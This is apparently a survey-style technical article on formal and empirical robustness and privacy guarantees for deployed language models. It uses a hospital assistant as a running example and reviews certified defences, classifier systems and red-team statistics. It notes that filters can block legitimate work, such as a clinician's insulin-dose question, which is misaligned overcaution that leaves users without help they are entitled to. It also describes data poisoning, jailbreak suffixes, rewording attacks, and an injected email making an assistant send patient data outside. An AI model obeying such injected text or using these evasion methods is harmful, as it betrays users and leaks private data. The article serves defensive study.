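# Provable robustness and privacy guarantees for deployed large language models

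## What a guarantee covers and what it assumes

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Hospitals, banks and public offices use these models in services that answer questions, summarise records and handle email. Operators of these services want to know that hostile input will not change what the model does (robustness) and that private data will not leak (privacy). Sometimes they can get a formal guarantee, which is proved to hold for every attacker of a stated kind if its assumptions are true. More often they get an empirical guarantee, which rests on test results and so covers only attacks like those tested.

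Most defences against attacks on language models, including safety training, still have no formal proof behind them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences appeared over 2023–2025. Developers of AI systems mostly adopt defences because they seem to work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, contrasts this with modern cryptography, which often has proofs of security under stated conditions.

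### From tokens to tools

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes text generation as a loop in which the software runs the model, picks a token and adds it to the sequence. The input sequence, called the prompt, usually contains standing instructions from the service's developer followed by the user's question. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens.

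The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. In pre-training, the developer runs the model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights when its predictions are wrong. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of data. As an example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a developer training a general model further on radiological images. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests.

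A model's training data doesn't include what a hospital learned about a patient this morning. To supply such information, developers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. They can also connect the model to tools, so that its output sends an email or queries a database and the result goes back into the prompt. A model that carries out a task this way is called an agent.

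Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for its clinicians. The hospital rents a model from a provider, who fine-tunes it on the hospital's old clinical notes and runs it on a cloud company's machines. The assistant retrieves passages from patient records and a library of treatment guidelines. It also reads incoming email and can send replies.

### The threats, stage by stage

The earliest attack is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data, often so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. Developers collect pre-training text from so many sources that nobody controls all of them. NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy a web domain that a training set still points to and replace the content there.

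An attacker can plant poisoned documents without access to training, by adding them to the store that the retrieval software searches. An example is a false dosage table in the hospital's guideline library. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of models sold as online services, cites an experiment in which planting five texts per question in a store of millions of documents gave an attack success rate of about 90%.

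In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes input meant to make the model give output it was trained to refuse. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* (Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues), the record of a November 2025 research seminar, includes a finding that about a third of end users admitted to jailbreaking their chatbots, out of play and curiosity rather than malice.

In prompt injection, the user is often the victim rather than the attacker. An outsider hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as an email to the hospital, and the model may follow them as if the clinician had typed them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt and then trust the response as if the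 two had been kept separate. Current models do not enforce that separation. NIST's examples include an email that makes an assistant forward private messages to the attacker, and another that makes it send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's contacts.

The remaining threats concern data alone. A model can retain specific training text, which is called memorisation, so the hospital's assistant might reproduce a sentence from an old clinical note. Even if it reproduces nothing, its answers might let someone work out that a certain patient's note was in the training set. Günnemann and colleagues point out that fine-tuning makes these threats worse than pre-training does, partly because fine-tuning datasets are small.

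Retrieved and stored records can leak more directly, since they are in the prompt as plain text. A user who should see only a summary can sometimes get the full passage by asking for it.

The provider can see patient data without any attack, because its servers receive every prompt as part of normal service, including any patient data the software has put into it. The company that hosts those servers may also be able to read the prompts.

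### The protected thing, the attacker and the assumptions

A guarantee against any of these threats has to specify what it protects, against whom, and under which assumptions. If any of the three does not match the deployment, the theorem is still true but does not apply there.

It is easy to misread what a guarantee protects. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically limits how much one unit of data can change the distribution of a computation's output, so the protection depends on what counts as a unit. Günnemann and colleagues note that the unit could be a single document, all the data belonging to one user, or a secret that several users share. If a hospital's proof takes one clinical note as the unit, a patient whose diagnosis appears in forty notes has a far weaker guarantee than a patient whose diagnosis appears in only one, although the same certificate of compliance might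 cover both.

As for the attacker, Zhou and colleagues sort the possibilities by access:

- a user who can only send queries
- a customer who can upload fine-tuning data
- an outsider who controls content that enters the prompt
- an observer of timing or network traffic
- the provider or a reseller
- a supplier of training data, models or software

The possible attackers do not form a ranking by strength. An observer, for example, sees no content but can watch other customers' traffic. Each research community usually assumes a different attacker. Work on computing over encrypted data assumes a curious provider, jailbreak research assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, and prompt injection research assumes a benign user and a malicious third party. Results from two of these fields may have no attacker in common, which makes them hard to combine.

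Assumptions tend to fail in the parts of a system that the proof leaves out. For example, a standard differential privacy proof assumes that adding or removing one record leaves the others unchanged. Developers commonly delete near-duplicate texts before training, which breaks this assumption because the presence of one record can affect whether others are kept. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that such steps, and filters on the model's output, create privacy leaks that invalidate guarantees proved for the model alone.

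### What the assurance rests on

A deterministic proof holds for every case within its stated range. For example, in RobustRAG, a defence for retrieval systems, the model answers from each retrieved passage separately and software combines the answers, so that a bounded number of corrupted passages cannot change the output.

A statistical proof bounds a probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers formal bounds on the probability that a model produces harmful output, accounting for the randomness in how it picks tokens. How much protection such a bound gives depends on how many times someone can try. If one answer in a thousand is harmful and results are independent, a user who asks a thousand times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

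Cryptographic proofs rest on a hardness assumption, which is that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a feasible time. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, so a provider could process the hospital's prompt without being able to read it unless somebody solved the underlying problem. Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, treats this as the standard to aim for, because the mathematics is public and the assumptions are explicit. The proof still holds only for a correct implementation, which is why cryptography has its own testing programmes and audits.

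Hardware protection requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. A trusted execution environment isolates a running program and encrypts its memory, and the chip can send the hospital a signed report identifying the software that is running. The report is only as reliable as the chip's design and the security of the manufacturer's signing keys. As Szyller points out, it also doesn't show whether the software is any good.

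Test results can be useful evidence, but they give no bound. In an exercise that took an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no participant found a universal jailbreak against a prototype with filters known as Constitutional Classifiers. NIST makes a fair case that such testing can close off many routes of attack and raise the effort required beyond what most attackers will put in. But relying on it means assuming, as Szyller objects, that the tester is the best attacker there is, and many tests do not come near that. Of the 20 defences against jailbreaks, prompt injection and similar attacks that Zhou and colleagues examined, only five had a full evaluation against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it.

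NIST also cites a theoretical reason for caution. If a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore doesn't rule out such a prompt, however well the model does in tests.

### One filter, tested and then checked by proof

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied several of these standards to the same three guardrail classifiers, which they trained on top of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier scores a prompt for harm and flags it if the score passes a threshold. All three performed well on ordinary test measures.

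For the proof they looked only at the classifier's final step. By then the classifier has turned the prompt into a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$. It multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues took the lists for 10,000 known toxic texts and drew boxes around them, with lower edge $l_i$ and upper edge $u_i$ in each direction. A higher total always gives a higher score, so the worst point in a box is the one with the lowest total. That point lies at the lower edge in every direction where the weight is positive and at the upper edge where it is negative, so its total is

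$$b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i.$$

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the classifier provably flags every point inside. No classifier passed, because every configuration of boxes contained points that the classifier would have let through.

They then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions and asked how likely a point drawn from them was to score above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced missed harm against false alarms, certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

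Good test scores are therefore compatible with a failed proof. The proof covers a region of internal numbers, and nobody can turn a failing point in that region back into a prompt, so some failing points may correspond to no text that anyone could write. A successful proof would also have been limited in scope, because the single box for Llama captured only 23% of the toxic texts held back for checking. The percentages describe points drawn at random, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately.

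### The hospital buys a proof

Suppose the hospital has its model fine-tuned with differential privacy, and the proof is sound. The guarantee limits what anyone can learn from the model about each clinical note in the training set. An email then arrives with a hidden instruction to send a patient's latest blood results to an outside address. The assistant retrieves the results from the record store and sends them. This leak does not violate the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only the training data and the blood results were never part of it.

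Encrypting the computation would have kept the provider from reading the prompt, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the malicious email would be encrypted with the rest of the prompt and the model would process it in the same way. A certificate against corrupted passages in the guideline library is a computed bound showing that no attack up to a stated size can change a given result. It does not stop a clinician from asking for a neighbour's record. A hard rule that the assistant may write only to addresses inside the hospital would have stopped this attack, but the provider would still see every prompt.

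A service could combine several guarantees, but there is little evidence on how well they work together. Only seven of the 120 studies in the survey by Zhou and colleagues dealt with more than one layer of a service, and none examined how protections at different layers combine. One untested case is a provider that uses sealed hardware but also reuses stored work between customers whose prompts begin the same way. Reuse makes the response to a repeated prompt faster, so one customer can check guesses about what another sent by measuring the delay. An audit of 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024 detected such stored prompts at eight, seven of which shared the store across users. The hospital's prompts might therefore be unreadable to the machine's operator while another customer could still guess what they contain.

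## Certificates for altered prompts

In many jailbreaks, the attacker takes a request that the model would refuse and adds a string of odd characters, swaps words or inserts a phrase until the model complies. A certificate against such attacks covers one original prompt and every alteration of it up to a stated number of characters, words or tokens.

The alterations are too numerous to test one by one. Llama 2, an open model that many of these experiments use, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token endings. The proofs therefore use arguments that cover all the alterations at once.

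### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the most common answer. An attacker who changes a small part of the input affects only some of the copies, which limits how much the vote can change. RobustRAG applies similar reasoning to retrieved passages.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to image classification. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter added random noise to images and proved that no change below a computed size could alter the winning label. A word can't be changed by adding a little noise, so text needed another kind of alteration. In 2020 Levine and Feizi removed pixels at random, and in 2021 Zeng and colleagues did the equivalent for text by hiding words.

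Suppose a defence takes a majority vote over copies of a 20-word prompt, each of which keeps 5 words at random and hides the rest. If an attacker changes two words, any copy that hides both is identical to a copy of the original prompt, so the model gives the same answer. The chance of this is $\binom{18}{5}/\binom{20}{5}$, or about 55%, so the attacker can influence at most 45% of the copies. If the model labelled 98% of the original copies harmful, it will still label at least 53% of the new ones harmful, and the majority vote will not change. With three changed words, the attacker can influence about 60% of the copies, which could be enough to reverse the vote, so the certificate covers at most two changed words.

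In general, for $n$ words of which each copy keeps $s$, an attacker who changes $d$ words can move the vote by at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

With two possible answers, the certificate holds if the winner's share of the vote, $p$, satisfies $p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$. Hiding more words makes $\Delta$ smaller but tends to lower $p$, because the model has less to read. A long prompt has too many possible copies to run them all, so the software estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate then has a small chance of being wrong, and the researchers choose that chance in advance.

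Two measures summarise the results over a test set. Certified accuracy at a given size is the share of inputs for which the answer is correct and the certificate covers at least that size. The average certified radius is the mean size of the certificates.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, computed certificates for safety detectors, which are models that label a prompt harmful or safe. The detector votes on copies of the prompt in which tokens have been replaced at random instead of hidden. To find the lowest "harmful" vote an attacker could cause, they ranked the possible copies by how much more likely each was to come from the original prompt than from the attacker's version. They then labeled copies "harmful" from the top of the ranking down, until the label's share of the original prompt's copies matched the share it had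 won in the detector's vote. The label's share of the attacker's copies is then the lowest possible vote. The average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o. It was 6.41 tokens for one based on Llama-3-8B, in a setting where the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the hiding argument to jailbreaks. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a copy hides every changed token. The theorem requires the winning answer to lead the runner-up by more than $1 - 2\rho$, but its proof establishes the result only for a lead of more than $2(1-\rho)$, which is a stricter condition. The certification procedure uses the theorem's looser condition, so the reported radii are unproven. In the 20-word example, it would certify nine changed words instead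 of two.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler argument to certify the detection of harmful requests, one that needs no random copies. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. To guard against added endings of up to $d$ tokens, the method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

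Now suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and adds an ending $\alpha$ of no more than $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is exactly $P$. If the filter flags $P$, erase-and-check must reject $P + \alpha$, whatever the ending contains and however the attacker found it. Over a set of harmful requests, the share that erase-and-check catches under attack is therefore at least the share that the filter catches when there is no attack:

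$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d.$$

Kumar and colleagues could therefore measure certified accuracy without running any attacks, by counting how many unaltered harmful prompts the filter flagged. Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the purpose, flagged 100% of 120 prompts. Those prompts came from the same collection as its training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would flag other kinds of harmful requests.

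The same argument works for text inserted elsewhere, provided that the software erases every piece the attacker might have added. The number of versions to check then grows quickly:

| What the attacker may add | Growth in versions to check | Versions for a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An ending of up to 20 tokens | $d + 1$ | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | about $n \cdot d$ | 1,811 |
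| Up to 6 scattered tokens | about $n^d$ | about 1.3 billion |

Checking a test prompt with DistilBERT on one data-centre GPU took a third of a second for two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for four, and 28 seconds for six.

The software must also let harmless prompts through, and each extra version of a prompt it checks is another chance for a false alarm. When it erased endings of up to 20 tokens, it passed 97% of safe prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with the DistilBERT filter. These rates were measured on prompts that had not been attacked, and the proof does not guarantee them.

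Erase-and-check can also reject honest users' questions, because the last 20 tokens of a prompt can never make it acceptable. Suppose a clinician asks the hospital's assistant what dose of insulin is lethal, so that she can set an alarm on a pump. One of the shortened versions contains only the question about a lethal dose, and if the filter flags it, the software rejects her full question too. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about safety detectors: 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger, so a certificate that covers such an ending guarantees the wrong label.

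The guarantee also inherits every mistake the filter makes. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of harmful prompts even when they were unaltered, and Kezins and colleagues found gaps in every guardrail classifier they checked.

### SmoothLLM and the fragile suffix

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that needs no access to the model's weights. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A judging program then decides which of the full responses are jailbreaks. The defence returns a response from whichever group is larger, or one not judged to be a jailbreak if the groups are tied.

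The design exploits the fact that small changes to the text can defeat one family of attacks. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack in this family, is an automated search that appends a near-gibberish suffix to a harmful request. When Robey and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in these suffixes, some kinds of alteration brought the attack success rate below 1%.

To get a certificate, they turned this observation into an assumption. A suffix is $k$-unstable if the attack fails exactly when $k$ or more of its characters change. From this they could calculate $\alpha$, the chance that a single altered copy defeats the attack, by counting how often random changes hit the suffix at least $k$ times. The vote goes wrong only if the attack succeeds on more than half of the copies, so the chance that the vote defeats it is

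$$1 - \sum_{j=\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}.$$

SmoothLLM's certificate is weaker than the ones above because its proof covers only endings that stop working in the way it assumes. If an attacker finds one that doesn't, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the ending is short, whereas erase-and-check covers any ending up to the stated length.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open model. Attack success did not drop to zero at any particular $k$. It decayed gradually. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, the curve that fitted best was

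$$\text{attack success after } i \text{ changes} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013.$$

This curve gives about 6% after five changes and 4% after six, then levels off at 1.3%. If the curve is right, the original assumption does not hold for any value of $k$.

They replaced it with a looser one. A suffix is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if, once at least $k$ of its characters have changed, the attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Let the prompt have $m$ characters, of which the suffix takes up $m_S$, and let the software change $M$ of them. Then

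$$\alpha \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i} \Big/ \binom{m}{M}.$$

The sum is the chance that at least $k$ of the changes land in the suffix. The bound assumes that the attack succeeds on every copy with fewer than $k$ changes in the suffix, although it would fail on some of them. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original certificate.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra work through a case in which an organisation wants jailbreaks of this type to fail at least 95% of the time. The prompt has 240 characters, the suffix takes up 100, and the software changes 24. The organisation accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the fitted curve first drops below that level at $k = 6$. On average 10 of the 24 changes land in the suffix, and the chance that at least 6 do is about 0.978. Multiplying by 0.95 gives $\alpha \ge 0.929$ for a single copy, which misses the target.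 The vote makes up the difference:

| Copies | Lower bound on the chance that the attack fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.929 |
| 3 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 0.997 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 |

Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, but by their own formula three are enough.

The figures in the lower rows may be unreliable. The formula requires the value of $\alpha$ for the suffix used in the attack, but $\varepsilon$ comes from an average over many suffixes. If one suffix in twenty survived every alteration and the other nineteen survived none, the average would still be 5%, but the vote would fail against that one suffix no matter how many copies the software ran. An attacker who found it could use it repeatedly. The analysis also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the altered copies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that anyone deploying the method would have to refit the curve for their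 own model and the attacks they expect.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a more general condition, which applies to any defence that votes over altered copies. For the vote to fail with probability at most $\delta$, it is enough that

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With ten copies and a permitted failure rate of 1%, each copy has to defeat the attack 98% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about how an attack breaks, but it doesn't supply $\alpha$, which has to be measured on existing attacks. Voting also makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so if a typical copy is more likely to comply than to refuse, running many copies makes the attack more reliable.

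### Synonyms and accidental changes

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a model's answer, and the change is harder for a person to spot than a gibberish suffix. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a sentence calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". Changing that word to "polite" can flip the model's judgement of whether the sentence is positive.

CluCERT certifies a language model's answers against certain changes to the prompt. It first asks a language model which words matter most and discards the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing random words with synonyms from a dictionary database and from lists of words with similar meanings. Some substitutions distort the text, so CluCERT groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The model answers each remaining copy, and CluCERT returns the most common answer.

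An attacker who changes $d$ words can move the vote by at most $\gamma\Delta$, which is the bound for hidden words, $\Delta$, multiplied by $\gamma$. The factor $\gamma$ is the greatest chance that the answer changes when a copy includes a changed word. Since $\gamma$ can be less than 1, the certificates can be larger than those for hidden words.

With GPT-3.5 and 2,000 examples from each test set, CluCERT's average certified radius was 1.58 words for judging the sentiment of short texts, 3.51 for sorting news articles by topic and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. The older method of only hiding words reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. CluCERT was also nearly seven times as fast as a method that uses a language model to fill in the hidden words.

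These radii are not strict worst-case guarantees, because nobody can compute $\gamma$ exactly. Wang and colleagues set it roughly equal to $p$, the winner's share of the vote, assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether a copy includes a changed word. An attacker would pick words that violate this assumption. For a winner with 80% of the vote, the approximation raises the tolerable $\Delta$ from 0.30 to 0.375. The proof also applies to the shortened text, but changing a word in the original could affect which words the model keeps. Finally, it treats a replaced word as having no influence on the copy, but a synonym from a dictionary depends on the word it replaces.

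Protection looks weaker when measured by actual attacks than by the radii. On Vicuna, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41% of the sentiment examples with CluCERT in place, compared with 52% under the older method.

Real prompts often vary without any attacker's involvement. One clinician types a colon where another uses a line break, and someone misspells a drug name. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify answers against random changes of this kind. They found that these changes scatter the model's internal scores around their usual values and also shift the average, often towards the wrong answer. They estimate the shift from pairs of clean and altered prompts and subtract it, which takes a single run of the model instead of hundreds.

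The certificate checks whether the margin by which the right answer leads on the clean prompt exceeds the expected shift plus an allowance for scatter. The allowance is about 3.2 standard deviations, because by Chebyshev's inequality at most 10% of any distribution lies farther than that from its mean. If the margin exceeds this total, the model gives the right answer on at least 90% of the altered versions.

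Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks that such changes made harder. For formatting changes, subtracting the shift raised the share of examples with a certificate from 9% to 56% for Qwen, from 9% to 36% for Olmo and from 8% to 17% for Llama. For typing errors and stray markup, the share rose from 32% to 64% for Qwen, from 9% to 14% for Olmo and from 21% to 30% for Llama. The correction usually lowered accuracy on clean prompts, by an average of 3% for Qwen with formatting changes but 16% for Llama with typing errors. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a hospital that rents its model doesn't have.

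A 90% guarantee of this kind is useful against typos but not against an attacker, who would look for the 10% of cases it doesn't cover.

### Rewording, length and cost

The largest gap in all these certificates is that they do not cover free rewording. In an attack called PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the target model complies. The result reads as ordinary prose and may share few words with the original. Lin and colleagues compared defences on Vicuna against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several strategies, and measured how well the model still followed ordinary instructions. Their own method alters each copy of the prompt and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before the model reads it.

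| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| Alter and repair | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

SmoothLLM stops most of the brittle suffixes and about half of the reworded requests. This fits Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curves, in which PAIR's success fell more slowly and levelled off higher. Changing a few characters does little to stop a reworded request because the attack depends on the sentence's meaning. PAIR succeeded only 6% of the time against erase-and-check, but that result is not guaranteed, since the method's proof covers only added tokens. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt to each defence, its success rose to 60% against SmoothLLM, 12% against erase-and-check and 22% against their own method.

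The last column shows how well the model still follows instructions under each defense. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both roughly halved this ability in this comparison, although Robey and colleagues had described SmoothLLM's effect on ordinary performance as modest. Repairing the copies recovered most of the loss.

The certified changes are also small compared with those that attacks make. An average radius of two tokens, or of one to four words, covers a typo or a swapped synonym. GCG suffixes often run to 20 tokens, and a reworded request can differ from the original in nearly every word. Kumar and colleagues certify up to 20 tokens, but only for text added as one contiguous block.

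Changes larger than a small radius can still fail, so the failure of known attacks doesn't show that the real radius is large. Chen and colleagues ran a strong attack with 20-token suffixes against randomised defences and measured over 60% robustness, although suffixes of that length ought to be able to flip a detector's decision. They concluded that randomness hindered the attacker's search, so there may well be working suffixes that no one has found.

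Protection also takes more computation as the number of copies of each question grows. Lin and colleagues' method took 0.7 seconds with one copy and 7.7 seconds with ten. CluCERT uses 1,000 copies to certify one answer, and Cheng and colleagues used 100,000. A hospital could pay to run ten copies of each question, but it could hardly pay to run a thousand.

Most of the evidence comes from small or old models. The values of $\varepsilon$ were fitted on two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the largest model used with any of these certificates is GPT-4o. The proof behind erase-and-check doesn't depend on which model it protects, so it also holds for newer models, but a fitted value of $\varepsilon$ applies only to the model it was fitted on.

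Erase-and-check has a more basic mismatch with the hospital's assistant. It assumes that the prompt is a harmful request disguised by added text, so erasing that text exposes the request. In a prompt injection, the clinician's request is harmless and the text the attacker added is the harmful part. If the software erases the malicious email, only the clinician's request for a summary of her inbox remains, and the filter has nothing to flag.

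## Filters and safety training, measured rather than proved

Most chatbots in use have no certificate of this kind. Their developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on the prompt and the answer, and monitor use afterwards. These defences apply to reworded prompts and prompts of any length, but the evidence that they work comes from tests.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Usually, people or another model then compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the preferred ones. This works well on plain requests. Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one of Anthropic's tests. Refusal training works less well on disguised requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*,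 86% of jailbreaks in an earlier test succeeded against a model without classifiers.

Classifiers can check answers as well as prompts, and the service blocks any exchange they flag. Monitoring happens after the user has received the answer, when the provider searches stored conversations for signs of misuse. The provider can then close an account or improve a classifier.

### Inside one classifier system

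Anthropic has published an unusual amount about its Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with, and a language model turns these rules into training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

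That version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Testers found they could disguise an answer so that it looked harmful only when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing.

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the final system starts with a probe. As the protected model writes each token $t$, it computes a long list of internal numbers, $\psi_t$. The probe's score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, $z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b$. Since the model has already computed $\psi_t$, the probe needs only a few hundred thousand operations per token, whereas even a small separate language model needs billions.

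Training the probe was awkward because each training label covers a whole exchange. An exchange that ends badly may begin with an innocent question, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weighted the error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

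where $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A low score on an innocent opening then costs almost nothing, while a confident false alarm costs a lot.

If the probe's score is high, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also scores the exchange. The final score gives 55% weight to the probe's score and 45% to the classifier's. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage.

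Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack four successive designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing overhead (first row = 100) | Real queries refused |
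|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design uses far less compute than the first, adding about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The gain in robustness is less certain. If the first and last designs were equally vulnerable, chance alone would make the last one look at least this much better about 15% of the time.

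Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning here one that got answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the third design either, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

The refusal rate of 1 in 2,000 is an average over all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in one month. A hospital's toxicologists would probably see more refusals, since their questions are closer to the forbidden subjects. In earlier tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

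When a low-compute screen runs first, any harmful traffic it clears skips the second stage. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a design that protected the model only when a classifier judged the prompt risky. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's probe avoids much of this problem by escalating far more traffic than the system finally refuses.

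### What zero successes supports

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ with 95% confidence:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trials without a success, the bound is about 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester reworded one idea 3,000 times, the attempts might all fail for the same reason, and the test would amount to little more than a single trial.

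The bound also covers only attacks drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. By this formula, Opus 4.5's perfect score on 150 coding requests bounds its failure rate at about 2%, but only for requests like those. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the same model refused only 78% of the time on a different set of 49 malicious prompts, each run ten times. With two added safety instructions, it refused 97% of the time.

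Small tests give loose bounds even when no attack succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of those that occur in deployment, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

A test of Opus 4.5 operating a computer seems to have been even smaller. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts per case. The other results after 200 attempts were 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, all multiples of one fourteenth, so there may have been only 14 cases. Zero successes in 14 cases would rule out only success rates above 19%. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks in this kind of setting succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt,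 or 57.1% with safeguards. The attacks may have improved between the tests, since Anthropic had said it would develop stronger ones.

### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how much retrying helps against Opus 4.5, using prompt injections that had already worked on several models. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

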